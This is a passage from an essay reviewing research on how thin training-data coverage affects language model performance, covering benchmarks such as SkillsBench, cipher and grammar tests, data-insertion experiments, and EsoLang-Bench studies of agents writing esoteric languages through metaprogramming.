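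Users can't do any of this themselves, but they can put documents in the prompt or have a search program retrieve them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much written guidance helps, using 87 realistic tasks in eight fields and guides written by people who knew the work. A guide could explain how to do a class of tasks but could not contain the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average success rate rose from 33.9% without the guides to 50.5% with them. The useful knowledge had to come from outside the model. When three of the agents wrote their own guides first, they did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no guide, partly because some of the guides were confidently wrong.

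With the guides, success rose by 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think the guides helped most where pretraining had covered the necessary procedures least. That would fit the idea that a document can make up for missing coverage, but without guides the agents did slightly better in natural science (42.0%) than in software engineering (37.6%). The science tasks may have been easier to explain. The average gain would probably also be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the guides made no measurable difference.

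Tools can make some training-data coverage unnecessary. A model with a calculator does not need to have seen every multiplication, and one that can run its code learns from the error message that a command doesn't exist. Mollick's keyboard games relied on this kind of help, as does the programming work Willison describes. Tools help less when there is nothing to run, as with the Auden course, which was dull but produced no error message.

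### Does patching concede the point?

Sceptics can accept all of this and say it proves them right. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observes that developers pay a whole industry to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't have to practise in advance with every program they might need. Patel argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, so developers who pay for it must expect models to keep generalising badly.

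For expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge by hand. Now specialists supply examples and a model learns from them. Millidge likewise thinks that covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and take a very long time. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises a stronger view held by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He thinks the world is vastly more complicated than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning after it leaves the laboratory.

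This is a good argument about generality, and Ng more or less agrees with it. He calls the process piecemeal and laborious, and says that people generalise much more widely from much less practice. But a person who needs a spreadsheet does not care how the model learned to make one. The patch is useful if it arrives soon enough and is worth more than it costs.

Barber and Denain report rough prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical training task and about $20,000 for a copy of a website, though a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that the computing for one task costs $480 per training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) each at $15 per million tokens. The total is $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks and wants to persuade developers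 to buy expensive ones, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

Suppose teaching a model a new skill takes 500 tasks, each costing $1,000 to create and $2,400 in computing, plus one copied website at $20,000. The total is $1.72 million. If the skill saves a user $5 each time, the savings equal the cost after 344,000 uses, which is not many for a common office job.

Patel's best example is an uncommon job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel agreed somebody could train a model on it but thought it would not be worth the trouble, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task would need another round of training. At the prices above, a laboratory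 that examined 2,000 slides a year and saved $5 on each would take 172 years to recover the cost. He thinks most jobs are full of such tasks, and people are valuable because they pick them up without special training.

One way around this is to explain the task in the prompt. If the biologist spent a day writing a guide, at a cost of $400, it would pay for itself after 80 slides, provided that she could describe what she sees and the model could follow her description. The other is for practice on some tasks to improve performance on others, which would spread the cost. According to the announcement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. The model improved on those tasks without a separate fix for each, though it is unclear how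 closely they resembled tasks in the training data. But one company founder told Barber and Denain that practice in mathematics carries over less well to other abilities.

Patel has since become much more optimistic about the technology's future. In December 2025 he expected AGI "in the next decade or two", and by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His forecast for 2030 is therefore no reason to think the laboratory's problem has already gone away.

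### What each reply has to show

Defenders of uneven models need to show a net gain on many kinds of work, for ordinary users as well as experts, to establish that the models are broadly useful as they are. A list of impressive projects isn't enough. Mollick, a professor, grades business plans for a living, but a small shopkeeper who asked for the same plan might not see what was missing. If only experts can use the models safely, the models could still be very valuable, but mainly to people who could already do the work.

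Rising scores alone don't show that the gaps will close, because developers will patch common, profitable tasks first, and those tasks dominate most averages. For the view that gaps can be closed to hold, they must also close for small laboratories, rare languages and trades with few customers, at a price somebody will pay and before the need has passed. The new skills must also work outside the practice environment. Where retraining is too expensive, the view depends on whether a model can learn an unfamiliar task from a guide, a few examples and a chance to try again.

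## Whether thin training data causes the gaps

Both sides mostly accept that models do worse where their training data is thin, but it is harder to show that the thin data is the cause. Tasks that people rarely write about may also be more difficult, or developers may have had less reason to train models on them. The cause matters because adding data will only close a gap if a lack of data caused it.

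### How researchers measure coverage

The most direct method is to search the training data. For arithmetic, a researcher can count how often a number such as 23 appears. For facts, counting how often two names appear together works better. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. When the two names rarely appeared together, counting either one alone did not predict whether a model knew the answer. Counting them together is still a crude measure, because only 33% of the 300 matched documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant.

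Searching a huge collection takes a lot of computing power, so some researchers estimate a subject's coverage indirectly. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page, and EsoLang-Bench counted public code repositories for programming languages. But page views don't measure how much people have written about a subject, and repository counts leave out manuals, private code and any exercises a developer has written for its own model.

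*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives each word in a text a probability of one in 20, its perplexity on that text is 20. Familiar text usually has a lower perplexity than unfamiliar text, and researchers can calculate it without the training data. However, perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not how much practice the model has had at the task. For example, a model can easily copy a random password, even though the password has a very high perplexity.

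Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare the vocabulary of a test with that of a training collection. If *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the test and *P*(*w*) is its share of the training data, the mismatch is

−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*).

A word that makes up one in a thousand words of the training data counts for about 10 bits, and one in a million counts for about 20. The formula averages these values over all the words in the test, so a lower score means a closer match to the training data. It doesn't account for word order, so a page of correct proofs and a page of wrong ones could get the same score.

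The worst problem is that none of these measures includes post-training data, and the developers of leading models mostly keep their pretraining data secret too. Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate the counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from a public collection. This may be good enough for pretraining, because a fact that is rare in one collection is likely to be rare in others. When they ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public collections, the correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). Public collections are a worse guide to post-training data, because a developer can commission thousands of examples of a task that hardly appears on the web.

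### What the frequency studies found

The early studies tested models that are now obsolete. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and a public training set. They ranked the numbers below 100 by how often they appeared in that set, then compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth and the rarest tenth. For multiplication, with two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common tenth. GPT-J did over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. For addition, where it got 88.2% right overall, the difference between the most common and rarest tenths was 16.8 points.

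Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so their coverage was thin only relative to the common ones. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on all of them. That seems right, but common numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier, so some of the 77.6-point gap may be due to difficulty. When the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, accuracy barely differed between common and rare numbers.

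Kandpal and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. To check whether the rare questions were harder, the researchers looked at how well people did on another set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions probably weren't confusing. But comparing people with the models isn't fair, because the people had a Wikipedia article to read and the models answered from memory.

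Mallen and colleagues wrote 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. On the 4,000 least popular, three models, the smallest with 6 billion weights and the largest a version of GPT-3, scored between 15% and 19%. Making models bigger helped mostly with popular subjects. But when a search program added one paragraph from Wikipedia to the prompt, a model with only 2.7 billion weights beat unaided GPT-3 on the least popular questions. The small model had evidently lacked only the information, not the ability to use it. On popular subjects the extra paragraph sometimes misled the larger models, so the researchers got their best results by adding it only when the subject was obscure.

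#### Ciphers

Difficulty is easier to keep constant with a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but it is more than 100 times rarer in web text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers mainly because they separate frequency from complexity in this way.

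McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. With a shift of 13, it correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, so someone who couldn't read the cipher would have no reason to doubt it. GPT-4 also got 42% of translations right for the most common version of Pig Latin, but only 23% for a rare version.

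The researchers then used a single cipher and varied the hidden message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences but only 13% of messages that were unlikely strings of words. The task was the same in both cases, so the model had had the same amount of practice at it. Counting how often a task appears in the training data would therefore not reveal this effect. It could matter to anyone whose correct answer looks odd, such as a clerk copying an unusual surname that differs by one letter from a common one.

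A year later, the group repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). o1 still did much better when the answer was likely text, with cipher accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The effect of task frequency had become much weaker. On all five pairs of tasks, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. For example, it scored 100% when making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, a much rarer request.

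Scores so close to 100% could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. With less likely messages, it was better at the common cipher than at the rare one. So reasoning training had greatly reduced the gap on these tasks but hadn't removed it.

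#### Grammar with rare words

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests whether more recent models still handle grammar when the words are rare. It builds on BLiMP, a set of 67 kinds of sentence pair. The two sentences in each pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives that one a higher probability. *FreqBLiMP* rebuilds all 67 kinds with nouns, verbs and adjectives of controlled frequency. The typical word in its rarest version is about 160 times less common than in its most familiar version. In one pair, the grammatical sentence is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman", and the ungrammatical one replaces "lugged" with "lolled".

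The comparison covered seven base models, including some from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. All seven gave much lower probabilities to sentences with rare words, but their accuracy, which was between 76% and 79% with common words, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Someone judging coverage by perplexity would have expected a much larger drop. Performance here fell with coverage but did not become poor, which supports the first step of the argument against usefulness but not the second.

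The losses were mostly in cases where a model needed to know something about a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object or whether a *bhikkhuni* (a Buddhist nun) is referred to as "herself". Matching "these" to a plural noun was about as easy with rare nouns as with common ones. This is some evidence against Marcus's view that neural networks have no good way to learn rules that apply to any word. It also fits the trivia results, since a model can apply a rule learned from common words to a rare one but can't learn facts about the rare word that way. However, the frequencies came from general word lists, so nobody knows how often each model had seen each word.

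### Adding and removing data

All of these compare things that were already common with things that were already rare, and those may differ in other ways. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial languages generated by simple machines, which let them set exactly how often a given pattern occurred. Analyses that only correlated frequency with learning led to wrong conclusions, because other properties of the languages varied along with frequency. Deliberately changing the frequency can avoid this problem.

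Kandpal and colleagues tested whether thin training data causes the gaps by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleting every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions, and retraining it from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had also done badly on them. The deletions removed about 30% of the training data and made the second model slightly worse in general, so not all of the fall is due to the missing facts. The result is still good evidence that models get common facts right because those facts appear often in their training data.

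A better way to explain a weakness is to add data and see whether the weakness disappears. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine BLiMP patterns on which it did worst, scoring below the 50% expected from guessing on each. For each pattern, they trained a new model with 1% of the web text replaced by synthetic documents in many genres, which contained about 3,000 sentences that followed the pattern. As a control, they trained another model with 1% unrelated synthetic text.

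Scores on eight of the nine patterns improved by 11.8 to 48.5 points. The table gives the results for three patterns, with invented sentences illustrating each.

| The model should prefer | No added text | 1% unrelated | 0.01% targeted | 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the shop that Ann visits has ever closed" to "The shop that only Ann visits has ever closed" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 41.9% | 69.4% |
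| "It's herself that Ann admires" to "It's herself that admires Ann" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| "The sisters who met Ann blamed themselves" to "The sisters who met Ann blamed herself" | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

The second row is the most striking, because a few relevant examples helped more with this pattern than a far larger amount of general text. At the 0.01% level, the training data contained only about 30 examples of the pattern, each repeated 20 times during training. They raised the model's score from 37.2% to 72.3%. Using a hundred times as much ordinary web text had left the score at 36.2%, and a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and more than 15 trillion tokens of training scored only 49.6%.

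The third row shows the pattern that did not improve. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that it is difficult because the verb's true subject is far away and a misleading noun ("Ann" in the example) is close by. The model may need many more examples, or it may be too small to learn the pattern at all, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The model was still guessing after the researchers supplied about 3,000 examples, so a weak score on a pattern with few training examples doesn't prove that the shortage caused it.

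There are also reasons to be careful about the eight successes. Two were still below 50% afterwards. The added sentences followed the same templates as the test, so the model had been trained on examples very close to the test. The model also has only 124 million weights, so a large model may respond differently.

A model's size seems to affect how much data it needs. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted two tasks into the pretraining data of an open model, OLMo, at controlled frequencies. The tasks were comparison and modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies too low for smaller ones. Mallen and colleagues, however, found that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at recalling obscure facts. The results may differ because every example of modular addition helps with every other, whereas learning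 one obscure singer's birthplace doesn't help with the next singer's. The same number of examples may therefore be plenty for learning a rule but far too few for learning a set of unrelated facts.

Kim and colleagues ranked web documents by how closely their vocabulary matched that of seven common tests, then trained models on the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, keeping the total amount of training text the same. In one of the two collections they used, accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit reduction in the mismatch between the vocabulary of the training text and that of the tests. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, although these shared about as much vocabulary with the seven as the seven did with one another. Choosing documents by vocabulary also changes their subject and style, so the words themselves may not have caused the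 improvement. Still, the experiment shows that a developer's choice of text can make a model's abilities uneven without any change to the model's design.

### Other explanations

The puzzle network described earlier helps test other explanations for the gaps, because Aatish Bhatia (not the Bhatia of the grammar study) made all of its training data himself. The boards it failed were easier than the ones it solved, so difficulty can't explain its gap. The network had no post-training, so that can't explain the gap either. Each tile had its own token, so the gap didn't come from how software splits text into pieces.

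The remaining possible causes are the examples and the way the network learned from them, and both seem to matter. A person who had watched a million solutions would surely recognise a finished puzzle. The network had instead learned to imitate the program that wrote the solutions, so closely that it made exactly the same moves on 2,996 of the 3,000 test boards. The thin data caused the failure, but only because the network needed to see easy boards as starting positions, so it is fair for sceptics to blame the way it learned and for developers to blame the data.

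The explanation is more complicated for large commercial models, which may do badly on rare tasks because developers don't reward those tasks in post-training. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that reinforcement learning works well when a model can start a task afresh, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions. On tasks that don't, models have to improve through weaker methods, such as imitating examples, or through skills that happen to carry over from elsewhere. In a December 2025 passage reposted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described reinforcement learning with automatic scores as the major new training stage that developers had added that year.

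Karpathy later added a second condition, that developers have to choose the task. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) describes how people noticed a big improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which some took for general progress. As he recalls, OpenAI had put a large amount of chess data into the pretraining set. He sums up his view as "verifiable" plus "labs care".

The same post includes a rough formula that multiplies verifiability, developers' attention, data coverage and economic value. The formula comes from a model-written summary that Karpathy read before he posted it. The multiplication can't be taken literally, since language models got better at chess even though there is little money in having them play it. But if Karpathy is broadly right, counting web pages will often give the wrong answer, as Lee's comparison of programming with selling also suggests.

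Karpathy's account is an alternative to the idea that thin *pretraining* data causes the gaps, but it is compatible with the broader idea that thin coverage causes them, since practice in post-training is also a kind of coverage. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to buy more text or build a practice environment.

Poor *tokenisation* is another possibility. Models receive text as tokens rather than as individual letters. Karpathy mentions their once-famous failure to count the letters in "strawberry", a common word, though developers have since fixed that example. White and Arase point out that tokenisers also tend to split rare words into more pieces. This could make a word harder to handle even if it appeared often in the training data. But splitting doesn't easily explain their results, because it would affect rare words in every kind of sentence, and models still did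 well at matching rare nouns to "this" or "these".

A model may also have learned a fact and be unable to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the most advanced had stored nearly all of them, and that most of the remaining errors were failures of recall. Letting a model write out its reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts it had stored but couldn't state directly, and this helped most with obscure facts. So the older explanation, that models never learned obscure facts because they had read too little about them, may no longer be right for the best models. But nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, and models may not have stored facts that appear only in a source like a parish newsletter.

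### Calling a failure "out of distribution"

Karpathy's post gives another example of a basic mistake. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, a leading model may tell them to walk because it is so close. Calling the question out of distribution doesn't explain the mistake, because a sceptic could use the training data to account for either answer. They could attribute the wrong answer to nobody writing down that the car has to be at the car wash, and a right answer to the large amount of text on the web about washing cars.

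The problem gets worse if "in distribution" includes anything a model could produce by combining things it has read. Howard, for example, treats the C compiler in Rust, a very large program, as familiar material in a new form. By that standard almost any success can count as familiar, and "out of distribution" comes to mean whatever the model got wrong.

A stricter definition can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the term means any problem that wasn't in the training data. The 15 puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, and Bhatia's network trained on a million of them, so the 3,000 boards in its main test were almost certainly not in its training data. Someone using this definition would have predicted failure on all 3,000, but the network solved 2,998. Its real weakness was boards close to the solution, which a random scramble almost never produces. That weakness could have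 been predicted from the training data before running any tests.

McCoy and colleagues made predictions of this kind about real models. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word would do better when the task was common, when the answer was likely text and when the question was likely text, even if none of this should matter to the solution. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. If GPT-4 had done equally well with both ciphers, that would have counted against their predictions. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected models to make mistakes, so their results are evidence about what makes errors more likely but don't measure how often people meet such errors in ordinary use.

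In the follow-up on o1, the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared, so the researchers made the tasks harder until it came back. They had a good reason, since a test that every model passes can't reveal a difference, but a prediction becomes unfalsifiable if researchers can always make the test harder. They also counted the tokens o1 used, a second measure of difficulty that can vary even when every answer is correct. The model used far more tokens on the rare version of two tasks and about the same number on the other three, so the prediction was only partly right.

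To make a good prediction, researchers therefore need to state in advance how they will measure coverage, which tasks they will compare and how large a difference they expect. They could use the results from Kim and colleagues to estimate that difference. If a new selection of documents from the same collection reduced the mismatch by a tenth of a bit, accuracy on the seven target tests should rise by about 1.4 points, with no consistent gain on the other tests.

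Someone choosing a model for an office could do something similar without access to the training data. Suppose two counties use planning forms that ask the same questions in a different order. Thousands of completed forms from one county are on the web, while the other county keeps its forms on paper. A person who blames thin coverage might predict that the model's error rate will be at least 10 percentage points higher on the paper forms, and that putting 20 completed examples in the prompt will remove most of the difference. If the model does equally well on both from the start, the prediction has failed, and the person can't explain the result away by saying that all planning forms are in distribution. If the model does worse on the paper forms and the examples don't help, the office has found a real weakness but should look for a cause other than the forms being missing from the training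 data.

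## Whether models can handle what their training data barely contains

The planning forms would make a fair test because both counties ask the same questions. Programming languages allow the same comparison on a much larger scale. A programmer can solve the same problem in Python, which has millions of public examples, and in a language with almost none, and a computer can check both answers.

EsoLang-Bench, the test on which top models did so badly in obscure programming languages, consists of 80 short problems written by Sharma and Chopra, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. One of the easiest is to add two whole numbers, and one of the harder ones is to count the prime numbers up to some limit. A program counts as correct only if its output exactly matches the expected output on six tests. Good models can easily solve the problems in ordinary languages. In the revised version of their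 paper, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript.

The models then had to solve them in five *esoteric* languages, which people invented for amusement or as a challenge. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can move through in four directions. Unlambda has no variables. Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which "a big big cat" stands for 4. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. Sharma and Chopra chose these languages because developers have no commercial reason to train models on them.

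### Scores without tools

The best score was 11.2%, or nine of 80 problems, in Befunge-98. The best scores in the other four languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. The models solved only problems from the easiest level. Some of these results came after several rounds of correction, in which the model received its program's output and the expected output.

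When Sharma and Chopra added three solved programs to the prompt, the average score rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They concluded that examples may not make up for knowledge that a model never acquired in training. But the original prompt already contained a manual of roughly 80 to 140 lines, including worked examples. The experiment therefore measured what three more examples add, which may be much less than the first few add.

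The Whitespace result is also odd because the models may have failed on problems whose solutions they had been shown. According to the revised paper, the three example programs in Whitespace printed "Hello World", added two whole numbers and summed the numbers from 1 to *N*. All three tasks are also among the 80 test problems, although the paper's first version says that the examples gave away no answers. If the revised list is right, these failures would suggest that the models had trouble producing the invisible characters, however well they understood the language. Sharma and Chopra did find that models kept adding visible text, such as an introduction in English, after being told not to.

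The paper's scores also call for some caution, because it is unclear which models they describe. The first version, from March 2026, listed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro among its five models. The revised version lists GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, with different settings for how randomly the models choose their words, yet every score in the two main tables is the same. Different models would be very unlikely to get identical results across so many combinations of language and prompt.

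The headline figures also differ between the two versions, though the gap is very large in both. Sharma and Chopra's project page, which follows the first version, reports an overall score of 3.8% for the best model in the esoteric languages, compared with about 90% in Python. The revised paper's 11.2% is the best result in a single language, and the 100% comes from running the same 80 problems in Python.

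### The same problems with tools

In June 2026 the group published a second study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), with different results. The researchers gave the same 80 problems to six agents. Each agent had a folder for its files, a command line and an *interpreter*, the program that runs code in the esoteric language. It could run its own tests without limit. It could submit up to three answers to each problem, and after each one it was told only how many of the six hidden tests it had passed. Files from earlier problems stayed in the folder. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

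The table gives the percentage of problems that each agent solved. For comparison, the first column shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in popular Python projects. The "xhigh" in GPT-5.4 xhigh is a setting that lets the model reason at great length.

| Agent | Python repairs | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
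| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The strongest agent had almost no gap left, while the weakest still had a very large one, even though their scores at repairing Python were within three points of each other. Those Python scores make the two agents look nearly interchangeable, which would be badly misleading for a job in an unfamiliar language. The researchers ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two between runs. One entry is uncertain because the paper's settings identify "Kimi K2.5" by the name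 of an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

The revised EsoLang-Bench paper reports a best score of 6.2% for GPT-5.4 xhigh in Brainfuck, and the June study reports 98.8%. If both labels are right, the same model got both scores on the same problems. The earlier prompt told the model to output only code in the esoteric language, whereas the agents in the June study could write and run any code. It is therefore risky to treat a model's apparent inability as a safeguard.

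Tools alone don't explain the change. In the first study, two slightly older agents also had an interpreter, and the better of them solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. The agents that succeeded in June had newer models and a more generous set-up, and they made better use of it.

### How Python can write Brainfuck

The best agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck. They wrote Python programs that produced it, a technique that Sharma and colleagues call *metaprogramming*.

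A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, with a pointer that marks the current cell. The command `+` adds one to the number in that cell, `-` subtracts one, and `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left. A full stop prints the cell as a character, and a comma reads one in. Commands between square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. The language has no variable or function names and no way to refer to a cell by number, so the programmer has to count the moves needed to reach it.

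Suppose the pointer is at cell 2 and the program should add the number in cell 5 to the number in cell 9. The code is `>>>[->>>>+<<<<]`. The first three arrows move the pointer to cell 5. Each pass through the brackets subtracts one from cell 5, moves four cells right, adds one to cell 9 and moves back. When cell 5 reaches zero, cell 9 holds the sum. If the pointer had started at cell 3, the code would need only two opening arrows, and a third would make every later step act on the wrong cell.

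An agent can use Python to do the counting. It writes a function, such as `add(5, 9)`, that outputs the right symbols. The Python code tracks the pointer's position, so if the pointer is at cell 2, the function can calculate that it needs 5 − 2 = 3 arrows to reach cell 5 and 9 − 5 = 4 inside the brackets. Other functions can give cells names, such as "carry" or "minus sign", and make sure that no two numbers use the same cell. Once `add` works, the agent can use it to build multiplication, then use multiplication to build other functions. If the finished Brainfuck gives a wrong answer, the agent corrects the Python and regenerates the whole program.

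Adding two whole numbers shows why it helps to write Python that generates Brainfuck. A Brainfuck program receives the digit 5 as a character with the code 53, so it has to convert it. A number may also have several digits or a minus sign, and no cell can hold more than 255. Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a solution by hand, which was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate Brainfuck that kept each decimal digit in its own cell. The generated code was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests. Opus reused the same Python functions on later problems.

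Before attempting its first problem in Whitespace, Opus wrote an 84-line program that turned readable commands into spaces and tabs. Its instructions had not suggested this, and the prompts for the other languages didn't mention the technique either.

### Which part of the help mattered

To find out how much metaprogramming contributed, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly. Out of 80 problems, the number GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29, and the number Opus 4.6 solved fell from 64 to 27. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the command line, which has other uses, so some of the drop may be unrelated to metaprogramming. The generators did not have to be in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it had to write them in JavaScript and 79 in Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 in JavaScript and 55 in Rust.

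A sceptic can fairly say that the agents succeeded by avoiding the unfamiliar language. They turned a task with thin training-data coverage into Python programming, which has some of the densest coverage, and did badly when the researchers prevented this. This fits the idea that models interpolate. But a sensible engineer given the same assignment would do the same thing, and the user still gets a working program.

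The weaker agents might have failed because they didn't think of the trick, or because they couldn't carry it out. The researchers tested this by giving three of them written advice based on how Opus had worked. The advice was to write a generator, build reusable parts, test locally and correct the generator instead of its output. In a second condition, the agents also received a small Python library for arranging cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers. The library contained no solutions to the test problems.

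| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the code, Sonnet did as well in Brainfuck as Opus had without help. In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mini similarly rose from 11 to 64, while Haiku stayed at 4. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently lacked working code more than the idea. Haiku had both and still couldn't put a solution together.

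The failure of written advice seems to conflict with SkillsBench, where guides written by people who knew the work raised success rates by about 17 points. The results may differ because the Brainfuck agents already had the rules of the language and received advice about strategy, whereas a SkillsBench guide could supply a procedure that the model didn't know. An office with an unusual internal system might therefore gain more from a few tested scripts than from a page of tips. It could pay a programmer or an expensive model to write the scripts once and then let a cheaper model use them.

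Letting agents test their code more times also helped some but not others. The researchers capped the number of times an agent could run its code on each problem at 3, 5, 15 or 30. Opus solved more problems as the cap rose. Haiku stayed near the bottom even with no cap, so seeing many error messages helped it little.

Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as much output as Sonnet used, so the better agents did not succeed just by writing more. Once Opus had a set of working functions, each new problem took less effort.

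### Does scarcity explain the low scores?

The rarest languages were not consistently the hardest, as they ought to have been if thin data caused the failures directly. Sharma and Chopra counted the public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that were labeled with each language in May 2026. They found 125 for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98. Yet in the first study, the best score was 11.2% in Befunge-98 and zero in Whitespace. In the second study, Whitespace was the easiest of the four languages, and three of the six agents solved every problem in it.

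The first version of the paper described a sharp boundary at 200 GitHub projects, below which models score almost nothing. By the later count, Befunge-98 also has fewer than 200 projects, yet it produced the best results. The labels are optional, so the counts are too low, and a difference between 86 and 125 may mean little. Something other than rarity must explain why Whitespace went from last place to first. The likely explanation is that spaces and tabs are awkward for a model to write directly but easy for a program to write.

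Brainfuck seems to be difficult mainly because it requires so much bookkeeping. In the first study, at most one in five of the Brainfuck programs the models wrote broke the language's rules, and most of the rest ran but gave the wrong answer. The models knew the eight commands but couldn't keep track of hundreds of arrows. Python removed the need to do so without adding any knowledge of Brainfuck.

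Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty can't be the main cause, because models have solved Olympiad problems in mathematics and made discoveries in algorithms. This isn't convincing, because counting arrows without a mistake is a different kind of difficulty from finding an elegant proof, and a mathematician might be very bad at it. They also point out that one of them correctly solved most of the problems in all five languages, using only an interpreter and the manual given to the models. That shows the manual was sufficient, but that person had time to test and revise, so the agents in the second study are a fairer comparison.

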